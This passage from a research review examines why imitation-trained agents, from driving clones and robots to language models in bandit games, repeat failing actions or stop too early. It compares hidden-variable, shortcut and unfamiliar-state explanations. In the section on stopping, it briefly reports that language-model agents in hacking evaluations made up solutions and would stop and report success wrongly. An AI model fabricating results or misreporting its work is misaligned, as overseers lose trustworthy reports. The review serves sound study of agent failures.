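In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), Ye and Namkoong trace this equivalence to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It applies to exchangeable sequences, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of their items. Ye and Namkoong propose measuring a model's uncertainty about a patient's mental state by having it generate the patient's future answers many times and checking how much they vary. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) uses generated outcomes to decide what an agent should try next, and proves that they closely resemble true draws of the hidden facts if the model predicts well. Like a statistician's simulated data, these generated outcomes are harmless as long as nobody counts them as evidence.

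A trained network matches this picture only approximately. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) explains that a network's step-by-step predictions always define probabilities for whole sequences, but de Finetti's theorem applies only if those probabilities do not depend on the order of the items. Ye and Namkoong point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not have this property by default. A transformer that predicts experts well will still generate sequences much like theirs, but a poorly trained one may not behave as though it had settled on any single θ.

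The chain-rule argument also limits what self-delusion can explain. At each step, the deluded agent does what experts with the same history tended to do. The gambling expert ignores results, so an agent that imitates it may keep pulling a losing arm. But most programmers who see the same error three times try something else, so a model that predicts programmers well should also try something else, however wrong its beliefs are. Self-delusion alone is therefore a poor explanation for a software agent that runs the same failing command fifty times, unless people in the training data persisted in the same way or the transcript no longer resembles anything they produced.

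### When the impossible happens

If an agent in the original prize-or-frog problem conditions on its choice of box 1, finds the frog and gets a second try, the transcript has no precedent. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, so the theory does not say which box the agent will open next.

A small correction would not fill this gap, because the agent's conclusion depends on which kind of error is rarer. Suppose the expert picks the wrong box once in a thousand tries, and a look inside a box is misleading once in a hundred. After opening box 1 and seeing what looks like a frog, the agent has odds of (0.999 × 0.01) to (0.001 × 0.99), or about 10 to 1, that the prize is in box 1, so it concludes that what it saw was misleading. If the two error rates are swapped, the odds become about 1 to 10, and the agent concludes that it chose the wrong box. Records without any errors cannot show which kind of error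 is rarer, so they support both conclusions equally well.

A trained network still outputs probabilities for the next action when the input is unlike those in its training data. This is called extrapolation. The probabilities depend on how the network is built and trained, and the Bayesian argument does not predict them.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. If an agent in the prize-or-frog problem did the same, it would give each box a 50% chance of holding the prize and would probably try the other box within a few attempts, ending the delusion by accident.

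Kang and colleagues found that the pattern can fail for inputs designed to fool a network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes another exception, in which networks continue the last trend they learned, so their outputs grow without limit as the inputs move further from the training data. This happens in networks that output an unbounded number and have no layers to keep their internal signals in a normal range. A language model outputs probabilities, which cannot grow without limit, so the first pattern seems more likely. But a transcript with one impossible line is otherwise ordinary, and a network may respond mainly to the ordinary part. It could then open box 1 again as though the frog had not been there.

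This case matters for real agents if their training records contain few failures. An expert who knows where a file is opens it on the first attempt. If an agent guesses the location and gets an error, its transcript may contain a combination of events that no expert produced. Its next action then depends on extrapolation, so a loop that starts there is not evidence of lock-in.

### Repeating a whole route

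So far, θ has determined a single best action, and the agent has repeated one action in a loop. If θ instead determines a plan, the agent can repeat the whole plan.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of two storerooms at opposite ends of a building. The expert in its training records usually knew which room held the parcel, and went to the correct one 90% of the time. The rooms are so cluttered that searching the correct one finds the parcel only half the time. After a failed search, the expert returned to the front desk and chose a room again, with the same 90% chance of choosing correctly.

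The robot doesn't know where the parcel is and happens to go to the wrong room. If it conditions on its choice of route, this multiplies its odds that the parcel is in that room by 9. A search is certain to find nothing if the parcel is elsewhere and has a one-half probability of finding nothing if the parcel is there, so the failed search divides the odds by 2. Each failed trip therefore multiplies the odds by 4.5. The robot will probably return to the desk and repeat the trip, which is a sequence of different actions that all result from the same false belief.

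A robot that treated its choice as an intervention would halve its odds for that room after each failed search. If it started with even odds and searched the same room three times, its odds would be 8 to 1 that the parcel was in the other room.

The example depends on weak evidence and an expert who had good reason to go back. Neither condition clearly holds for the repeated trips in Dark-Room that Schmied and colleagues call delusions. Crossing a square without getting a reward is conclusive evidence that the goal is somewhere else. An expert who knew the goal would have no reason to cross the same empty squares again, so a false belief about the goal doesn't by itself explain the agent's repeated trips.

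Language-model agents also repeat single actions and sequences of actions. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) gives examples from ALFWorld, a text-based household game. In one, an agent that has to look at a pencil under a lamp examines the same desk several times in a row before picking up the pencil. In another, an agent alternates between two actions. The desk example is hard to attribute to a hidden variable, because every reply from the game listed the pencil among the items on the desk.

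### Stopping instead of repeating

Self-delusion makes an agent repeat itself only if the expert would have continued, and makes it stop if the expert would have finished.

Suppose one of five fuses has blown. In the training records, the electrician knows which one it is, replaces it, and always leaves without testing the lights. An agent without this knowledge replaces a fuse at random. If it conditions on that action, it becomes certain that it has replaced the right fuse, so it leaves as the electrician did. In four episodes out of five, the lights are still off. An agent that treated its choice as an intervention would still assign an 80% probability to the blown fuse being one of the others, so it would have a good reason to test the lights. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes a padlock game with the same pattern. The experts know the code, so the model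 predicts no further attempts after its own guess.

Here the false belief lasts until the episode ends because the agent ends the episode itself, without ever collecting evidence against the belief. Ortega and Braun describe a related problem for the control rule, in which the evidence that would distinguish two hypotheses is available only in places the policy avoids, such as the light switch in the fuse example.

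Counting loops would therefore miss some cases of self-delusion. But an agent that stops early is not necessarily deluded. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), AI safety institutes from several countries tested two language models on hacking exercises. The first model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and the second in fewer than 10%. The second made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 12.4% for the first. In one transcript, an agent said it was giving up, then said so again on its next turn.

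The institutes did not test whether self-delusion caused any of this. One agent that gave up said the exercise was probably too difficult for it, which is the opposite of what the agent in the fuse example believes. Self-delusion would more naturally lead an agent to stop and report success. An automated scan of the transcripts found made-up solutions in a large minority of attempts, but a model can also make up a solution without drawing any conclusion from its earlier actions.

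## Imitation experiments in simulators, cars and robots

Engineers saw driving systems trained by imitation repeat their own actions years before anyone had a theory of self-delusion. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, a 2005 conference paper by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, described a vision system for off-road robots that learned to output the steering angle a human driver had chosen for each camera image. According to Swamy and colleagues, people who give such a learner a history of past states and actions have often found that it just repeats its last action. They call this latching, equate it with self-delusion, and list reports of it in steering (in the off-road robot), braking and acceleration. Experiments support this interpretation in some tasks and contradict it in others.

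### When more information makes a driver worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints results from Wang and colleagues, who cloned a driver in the video game GTA V. A clone given a record of the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings of the expert better than a clone without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Some history should improve a cloned driver, because several camera images in a row show how fast the car ahead is moving and a single image doesn't.

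De Haan and colleagues explain such results with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is almost always on when the driver is braking, so a clone can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the clone never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. They call this causal confusion, since the clone mistakes an effect of the driver's action for its cause.

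De Haan and colleagues trained two clones on each of two standard control tasks and three Atari games. One clone got the ordinary input. The other also got the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. The clones with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the other clone but scored lower.

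These results are hard to attribute to a hidden variable. The clones with the ordinary input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, so that input already contained the information they needed. Adding the previous action made the clones worse even though it removed none of that information.

An agent can latch onto a failing action even without seeing any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate a driving program in CARLA, a realistic simulator of urban traffic. The model received one camera image, a route command such as "turn left", and its current speed. It sometimes stopped at a light and never moved off again. They called this the inertia problem, and counted an episode as a case if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds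 before time ran out.

Codevilla and colleagues propose that this inertia comes from a bias in the data. A car that is standing still in the recordings is nearly always still standing a moment later, so zero speed strongly predicts not accelerating. The clone has no memory of braking, but its current speed reflects its earlier actions. When they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, the share of episodes that failed because of inertia rose, because most of the added driving was similar to what the data already contained.

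They reduced the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual cues about motion from the road. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

### Measuring the copying

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked for direct evidence that clones copy previous actions. They used six simulated robot bodies, including a hopper and a two-legged walker, and hid velocities and forces from the clones. Each clone received the joint positions from the current and previous time steps, from which it could estimate its speed and, roughly, its previous action.

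For each clone and each expert, they then trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the last nine actions alone. If a clone mostly continues what it was doing, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. The squared error on the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error on the expert's for the hopper, less than a third for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about one thirty-eighth for a humanoid.

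A clone can be more predictable than its expert without copying anything. Training it to minimise squared error makes it output something close to the expert's average action in each situation, which removes any randomness in the expert's movements. But the more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the less of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some clones also failed visibly. One walker fell over because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

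Even so, clones with a history outperformed clones without a history in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, adding the history raised the clone's reward from −38 to 820, compared with the expert's 1,336. Latching can therefore limit a clone's gain from its history without making the history harmful overall.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, ran a more direct test in CARLA by changing the clone's image history. They picked moments when the car was moving and the clone's output was to keep driving. They then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still, and ran the clone again. A clone that responds to the road should still drive, because the road is the same. The ordinary clone switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases.

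This shows that the clone's decision depends on what it seems to have been doing, but a self-deluding driver would also fail the test. The expert in CARLA is a program that reads the positions of cars and pedestrians directly from the simulator. When it stands still, there is usually a reason, which may be hard to see in a small camera image. A clone could therefore treat its own standstill as evidence of an obstacle it cannot see, and it would then behave just like a clone that had only learned to repeat its previous actions.

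### Hiding a fact on purpose

Swamy and colleagues produced latching from a hidden variable under controlled conditions. In the five-armed bandit, a gambling game, they varied how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is wrong. They ran each combination for 2,000 steps in 100 trials.

Both learners calculate exact probabilities by Bayes' rule, and neither uses a trained network. The offline learner conditions on its own past pulls, as behaviour cloning implicitly does, and the on-policy learner treats its own past pulls as interventions.

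A slight change in either kind of noise could decide whether the offline learner matched the expert or stayed with its first arm, as expected from the lock-in threshold. The on-policy learner matched the expert except when the signal was wrong exactly half the time, which made the task unsolvable because the signal carried no information. The offline learner tolerated noisier signals when the expert made more mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that an error-prone expert's records look more like a novice's, so the gap between training and use is smaller.

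This clearly shows that treating one's own actions as an expert's is enough to cause latching. But because the learners are calculations, the result doesn't show whether a trained network makes the same mistake. To test that, Swamy and colleagues used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The expert always knew the target. The HalfCheetah learner was told only whether it was currently above or below the target, and the Ant learner couldn't see the target until step 200.

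They compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert labels situations that the learner's own actions lead to. They tested each method with only the current state as input, and with the last few states and actions added. Adding this history made behaviour cloning worse on both robots but did not do comparable harm to DAgger. On HalfCheetah, the DAgger learner with the history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it.

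This comparison is less well controlled than the bandit experiment. Swamy and colleagues gave both methods similar amounts of computation, but on HalfCheetah DAgger also collected 180 labelled runs beyond the 25 demonstrations that both methods had. The versions with a history also used a different kind of network. And the above-or-below signal is always correct, whereas self-delusion should be strongest when feedback is poor. An expert who read "too slow" several steps in a row would speed up, and so should a learner that predicts the expert well.

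The Ant result raises a similar doubt. Once the target appears at step 200, the learner has no reason to infer it from its own behaviour, so any false belief about it should end immediately. Every learner's error fell at that point, but DAgger's fell further than behaviour cloning's, so behaviour cloning seems to have had some other problem that seeing the target didn't solve.

### Early mistakes and lasting ones

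Swamy and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem about very long episodes, which bounds how much less reward per step a learner can get than its expert. For an offline learner, the bound is the sum of its errors at every step. For an on-policy learner, the bound depends only on its long-run error multiplied by the most reward that a single mistake can lose when an expert takes over and repairs it.

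Suppose a learner's error is 0.5 in each of the first ten steps, while it is still finding out what the expert knew, and zero afterwards. The offline limit on the gap is then 5, and the on-policy limit is zero. Rewards in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2 and the offline limit guarantees nothing. The difference matters here because a learner that lacks the expert's information will inevitably make early errors.

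The on-policy guarantee depends on several assumptions. The history must eventually reveal what the learner needs to know about the hidden fact, and the learner's class of models must contain a policy whose errors disappear over time. Most importantly, the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes. The bandit satisfies this last condition because every arm remains available after a wrong pull. Swamy and colleagues also made their bandit learners occasionally pull an unintended arm, so that no arm went permanently untested.

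They show that the offline limit can be realistic with the example of a learner walking along a cliff. At step t it steps off the edge with probability 1/(t + 1), and after falling it receives no further reward. Its error shrinks towards zero, but it will almost surely fall, and the chance that it is still on top after 999 steps is 1 in 1,000. The example has no hidden variable, so it illustrates the harm of irreversible mistakes, not self-delusion. Interaction would not guarantee success either, because a fall is irreversible.

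### A padlock with five unknown switches

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the false belief itself in a trained network. It uses a game in which a padlock has 15 switches, each up or down, and opens when all of them match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training games know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed positions but has to guess the other five.

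In the records, a success marker follows once the expert has flipped the last switch that needed flipping. The model therefore assigns a high probability to the lock opening after its own guesses too. The paper's delusion measure here compares the model's probability for the success marker with the true probability. For the model trained only on experts, the measure was 1.386 nats, the same value that results from being certain of an event whose true probability is one in four.

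The researchers then had the model play, marked the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on these games. The delusion measure fell to 0.177. The share of games the model won rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The model had learned that its guesses usually fail, but it had not learned to search. Five unknown switches allow 32 combinations, and flipping each switch once, one after another, tries six of them, or 19%. Both success rates are close to that figure. A player could try all 32 combinations with 31 well-chosen flips, but no expert had ever needed to, so neither the experts' games nor the model's own contained good examples of such a search. Correcting a false belief removes one reason to stop too early or to persist with a bad guess, but it doesn't supply a better plan.

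Predictor-policy incoherence is the paper's name for the second failure it covers, which occurs in its card game. In tic-tac-toe, training a model on its own games for two rounds raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it was asked to win and moved first.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

Researchers have proposed three explanations of latching. They aren't mutually exclusive, but they imply different remedies.

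| Explanation | What it requires | What should end the latching |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | An expert who acted on a fact the agent cannot see | Showing the agent the fact |
| Shortcut | Expert actions that seldom change, and an input that reveals the last one | Training in which copying no longer pays |
| Unfamiliar states | An error that takes the agent somewhere the records don't cover | Records of recoveries from such errors |

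*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the shortcut explanation using a policy that only repeats the expert's last action. This policy is wrong only at changepoints, the moments when the expert does something new, such as moving off when the light turns green. If changepoints make up 1% of the recording and each counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.01. A clone that responds to the traffic lights but slightly misjudges the throttle might have an average error of 0.02. Training would then select the copier, although it would never leave the first red light.

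In expert driving data from the CARLA simulator, actions usually change little from one moment to the next. Chuang and colleagues found that the squared change in steering and acceleration between successive moments was below 0.001 in 69% of cases and 0.1 or more in only 9%.

A perfect predictor wouldn't take the shortcut, because it would also get the changepoints right, but under the hidden-variable explanation it would still latch. Both explanations fit the familiar finding that a clone with a history often predicts held-out recordings better than one without, yet drives worse. Past actions help to predict an expert's next action, either because they reveal what the expert knew or because people tend to carry on with what they are doing. Drifting into unfamiliar states would produce the same symptom, since the held-out recordings contain only the expert's states.

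An experiment can separate the explanations by keeping the history in the input and changing only whether the agent sees the hidden fact. If latching stops when the agent can see the fact, hiding it was responsible. If latching continues, the experimenter can make the expert change its actions more often and see whether that reduces latching. Training the agent on records that include recoveries from errors would test the remaining explanation.

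Wen and colleagues came close to the first part in 2021. They ran clones with and without the car's speed as an input in CARLA's densest traffic. The table gives the percentage of test episodes each clone completed.

| Clone | Speed shown | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current image and six earlier ones | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Same history, with changepoints weighted more heavily | 43.4 | 36.8 |
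| Same history, trained with DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 |

The history helped the clone a great deal when the speed was hidden, but made it worse when the speed was shown and a single image held nearly everything it needed. A false belief about a hidden fact should matter less when less is hidden, so this pattern suggests that the clone learned a shortcut instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the success rate of the image-only clone varied by almost nine points across three training runs, which is close to the size of the drop, and the expert still knew the exact positions of other cars.

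The same data are evidence that unfamiliar states don't fully explain latching. Latching persisted even though all the clones in the table learned from CARLA recordings that include deliberate disturbances, which force the expert to show how it recovers.

Latching evidently has more than one cause, since the two clearest cases have different explanations. In the bandit, the learner calculates exactly, so it can't be relying on a shortcut, and because the expert makes mistakes, any sequence of pulls could appear in the records. That leaves only the hidden variable to explain the latching. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, the clones did well without the extra input, so a shortcut is the natural explanation. Seeing an agent repeat itself is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

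These designs also don't show how common the hidden-variable kind is. In the bandit, the running tasks and the padlock, the experimenters chose a fact and hid it. They showed that this can cause trouble in a trained or calculated learner, but not that the facts missing from ordinary recordings cause much of the latching that engineers see. Nobody has a list of what a human driver knew, so nobody can give that information to the clone and see whether the latching stops. This would be feasible in CARLA, where the expert is a program with known inputs. Researchers could give the clone the same positions of cars and pedestrians that the expert receives, then repeat the test in which Chuang and colleagues replaced the history with copies of the current image.

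### Can better use of recordings cure it?

Several groups have tried to stop latching using only the expert's recordings, without any new interaction. In 2020, Wen and colleagues trained a clone together with an opponent. The clone compresses its observations into a short code, and the opponent is trained to recover the previous action from that code. Training rewards the clone for predicting the expert's next action and penalizes it when the opponent succeeds. Since the previous action is partly useful for predicting the next one, they also give the opponent the next action, so that the clone isn't penalized for keeping information the two actions share. This method raised the walker's reward from 592 to 1,296.

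Their simpler 2021 method trains a small copier on past actions alone, finds the moments where the copier fails, and gives those moments more weight when training the clone. If each changepoint in the example above counted five times, the copier's error would rise from 0.01 to 0.05, while the error of the clone that watches the lights would barely change. Chuang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict only how the expert's action changes, based on the history. Their clone passes the features this network extracts to a second network, which receives the current image. It completed an average of 52 runs in dense traffic in the training town, compared with 34 for an ordinary clone with a history. In the test with the copied images, it switched to stopping in 16% of cases instead of 41%.

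Swamy and colleagues object that no such method can have strong guarantees. They argue that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching, and that good results for offline remedies in simulation may not carry over to real problems.

The measured results don't follow that ranking. On the same runs in CARLA, DAgger completed 43 and the clone from Chuang and colleagues completed 52, although DAgger could ask the expert 150,000 questions. DAgger also did worse than the reweighted clone in both columns of the table. There it averaged 18.5 km/h against the reweighted clone's 14.9, but had 60 collisions against 43. With the simulated walker, DAgger's result depended on the number of questions. After 100 questions it earned 701, well below the clone trained against an opponent, and after 1,000 it earned 2,170.

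The two sides disagree less once we distinguish the kinds of latching they address. The offline remedies discourage the learner from copying past actions, which helps if the cause is a shortcut. They would do little in the bandit, where the expert's switches between arms are random slips, so giving those switches extra weight wouldn't teach the learner which arm is best. (Wen and colleagues warn that their method could magnify errors in the recordings.) Removing past pulls from the input wouldn't help either, because the learner needs them to interpret the signals.

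Swamy and colleagues are therefore right about the hidden-variable kind, at least where the learner can't tell from recordings alone which actions were informed. Their claim that interaction is necessary goes further than their theorem, which proves only that an offline learner fails on some problems even though its error shrinks to zero. Many practical problems may not be among them.

### Robots with longer memories

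Robot builders have mostly avoided the problem by giving their robots almost no memory. *BPP* (2026), which presents a method for robots that need memory, notes that most high-performing robot policies still act on the current observation alone, because adding a history often makes them worse. It adds that copying past actions is only one risk, since a policy can learn any of the many accidental patterns in a long series of images. Its method gives the robot a few meaningful frames from its past instead of all of them.

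A robot without memory can get stuck for the opposite reason. If it reaches for a cup, misses, and sees the same scene as before, it cannot tell that it has already tried. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, report that policies with short histories can keep repeating the same failing motion. As with the agent that moves back and forth between two squares, this loop can occur without a false belief, and more history should make it less likely.

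Agarwal and colleagues also question how much harm a long history does. They trained close to 200 policies of a common type called Diffusion Policy, which produces a short series of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. The tasks included pushing a block to the centre of a table and then back to its starting place, which the policy had to remember. With half the usual number of demonstrations, long histories reduced performance on several tasks. With more demonstrations and a suitable network, most of the loss disappeared. One older network design failed badly with long histories on the same data, and they suspect that earlier pessimism about long histories came partly from testing that design.

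Robots with long histories that managed to push the block to the centre and back usually returned it to the right side. When they failed, the cause was mainly clumsy pushing rather than faulty memory. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies had overfitted to too few demonstrations and then drifted into states they had not seen. This unfamiliar-states explanation would account for why more data helped, whereas more data wouldn't cure self-delusion. They add that nobody has yet tested rigorously whether causal confusion affects this type of policy.

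Designers are starting to feed robots their own past actions. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) adds an action memory to a model that turns camera images and spoken-language instructions into movements, so that the robot can tell apart moments that look alike but belong to different stages of a task. This is a good reason to keep a record of past actions, but the record also gives the robot the input on which both copying and self-delusion depend.

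A small test task in *Workspace Models* (2026) shows how the two uses could conflict. An agent starts at 0 and has to reach either −1 or +1 by a deadline, but it sees which one only once, at a random moment. Suppose its memory no longer reaches back to that moment. Its direction of travel is then a useful reminder of the goal if it turned that way after seeing the goal, but false evidence if it was already drifting that way beforehand. The agent can't tell which happened from its last few steps.

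## Controlled tests on language models

Researchers have turned the gambling machine into a text game for ordinary language models. The model reads a description of several buttons that pay out with different fixed probabilities, along with the results so far, and chooses which button to press next. Self-delusion should do the most harm when a model has to discover a hidden fact from noisy results, as it does here. But the model has not trained on records of an expert who knew the best button in this game, so if it gets stuck, the cause may be something other than self-delusion.

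### Buttons a model never presses again

In early tests where models chose repeatedly among five buttons, GPT-4 often stopped choosing the best one and never returned to it. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and most games lasted 100 rounds. The 32 prompts differed in their cover story and answer format. They also differed in whether they hinted that the model should explore, whether they asked for written reasoning, and whether they listed every past round or only summarized the results for each button.

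The main measure was the suffix failure. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the model never picks the best button from round t to the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually set t at the halfway point. An agent pressing buttons at random would miss the best one for 50 rounds in a row only about once in 70,000 runs.

Suffix failures measure persistence directly, because an agent that has stopped pressing the best button gets no more evidence about it. Extra rounds are therefore unlikely to help. Total reward can hide the problem. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward over 100 rounds than Thompson sampling, although 5 of its 10 runs were suffix failures. Other runs had settled on the best button almost at once. An agent that switches among the four worse buttons until the end also has a suffix failure, even though it isn't repeating a single action.

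In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of its 20 runs. Thompson sampling had a rate of 1% in the 100-round game. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did much worse. The only combination of model and prompt that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of past results and written reasoning. Over 200 rounds, this combination had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs. The rate was 12% when the prompt gave the raw list of rounds instead of the summary. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button, the suffix failures disappeared, but the model pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end.

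An agent can have a suffix failure without any false evidence from its own actions. A greedy agent tries each button once and afterwards always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button fails on its first trial with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four succeeds on its first trial with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. If both happen, the best button's average is zero and another button's average stays above zero forever, so the agent never presses the best button again, even though its record of the results is accurate. This sequence alone accounts for suffix failures in 35% of runs, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured 48% for the greedy agent.

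Greed doesn't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour either. With the simplest prompt, the model chose the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, so it often stayed with a button that its own results did not favour, which could be a sign of self-delusion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran an easier game with four buttons, where the best gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The conditioning agent of Ortega and colleagues got stuck on wrong arms at these reward rates, but GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts. GPT-4 therefore probably gives its own presses much less weight than that agent did.

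### Newer models and longer games

GPT-5 still settles on one option early in a similar game. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to hand arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt showed each helper's record so far. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the same helper in nearly every round, and in many runs it was the worse one. Choosing the worse helper every time loses only about five correct answers in 50, and the difference between the helpers is hard to detect in so few rounds. Still, a standard exploration algorithm given the same task usually moved towards the better helper.

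GPT-5's early commitment is hard to attribute to copying a long list of its own past choices, because the prompt gave running totals instead of such a list. But the totals included how often the model chose each helper, so it could still have treated its own preference as a sign of quality. Greedy selection, which means always choosing the helper with the best results so far, would produce the same behaviour.

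Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion, two steps that a bandit game mixes together. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with no reward, and then names the button it thinks is biased. Across eight models, extended reasoning before each answer cut the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as the human players did, but every model chose its presses worse than the humans did.

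This result counts against self-delusion in models that reason at length. A model that took its own presses as evidence would tend to name the button it had pressed most, whatever the colours were, so its conclusions would be less accurate. The models' remaining weakness was instead mainly in choosing what to test. The rules of the game may help, because the prompt states that the model is choosing buttons without knowing the answer.

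Small models can be far more rigid. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran Llama-3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), for 500 rounds at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and at 0 the model always writes the most probable text. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, 90% of the 20 runs were suffix failures, compared with 85% at 1 and none at 1.5, although the model also produced more invalid answers at 1.5.

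At a temperature of 1, random sampling gave the model many chances to pick the best button. If the model had given that button even a 1% probability in each round, it would have missed it for the last 250 rounds in only 8% of runs. It must therefore have given almost all the probability to the button it chose. Model size matters less above a certain point. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) excluded two models with eight billion parameters because they explored too little, and found that a model with 14 billion did about as well as one with 32 billion.

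Training on the game raises rewards but can make suffix failures more common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits and tested it in 64 games of 300 rounds. Before training, the model had no suffix failures from round 150 onwards and picked the best arm 63% of the time. After training by four different methods, it picked the best arm 80% to 86% of the time but had suffix failures in 4.7% to 9.4% of games, which is only three to six games per method. The exploration algorithm used as a teacher also had three.

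The written reasoning of one trained model shows how it could abandon an arm. The teacher scores each arm by adding a bonus to its average reward. The bonus is 0.5 × √(ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. This bonus grows while an arm goes unpulled, so the agent eventually tries the arm again. For an arm pulled twice, the bonus is 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300. The trained model wrote ln(N + 1) in place of ln t, so its bonus for the same arm stays at 0.37 until it pulls the arm again, which may never happen. This failure would come from the wrong formula, not from a false belief about past actions.

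### Correct reasoning and the wrong button

If false beliefs caused these failures, a model's reasoning ought to show them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this on Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. (Thomas Schmied also led the Dark-Room study.) They told the version with 27 billion parameters to write out the exploration algorithm, calculate each arm's score, and act on the result. In 87% of cases the calculation pointed to the right arm. Yet in 58% of those cases the model chose the best of the arms it had already tried, and in only 21% the arm that its own calculation recommended. (The paper's introduction puts the first figure at 64%.)

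Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. It is hard to explain by the model's beliefs, because the model wrote the correct conclusion just before taking the wrong action. The gap also limits how far better reasoning can improve the model's choices. When the surrounding program made the model try every arm once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter version almost matched the exploration algorithm, so it could use results well once it had them.

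Another test examines self-delusion more directly. The researchers generated game histories by choosing among ten arms at random, then repeated the last action up to 100 times and looked at what the model did next. The two-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when that action's rewards were low, which the researchers call frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from choosing at random, and became less certain of its choice as the repetitions increased.

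An agent that treats its past actions as an expert's would behave like the small model, because each repetition would make it more confident, whatever the reward. A model that simply copies would do the same. Neither explanation fits the large model's behaviour well. That behaviour is also the opposite of what we might expect if self-delusion came from good prediction, since a stronger predictor should be better at inferring from past actions who chose them. Perhaps the larger model made better use of the prompt, which describes it as a bandit algorithm, and therefore as an agent that does not know the answer.

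Reinforcement learning on the game reduced the small model's frequency bias without removing it. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the rate stayed high in histories with many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from pre-training on recorded text, and compare it to the way clones in driving and robotics copy their previous action.

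### Recording a failed call

Most agents face a simpler situation than a bandit. They run a command, receive an error, and have to try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how the record of a failed command affects the chance that a small model writes the same command again. Suppose C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the call that fails, and o is the error message. The corrective gain is

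G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o).

Both terms give the probability of the same string, the first before the failure is in the transcript and the second after. A positive gain means the record of the failure made the failed call less likely, as its designers intended, and a negative gain means it made the call more likely.

Adding a and o to the transcript puts the text of the call where the model can copy it and also reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, n, which acknowledges the call without revealing how it went. The copying part is then

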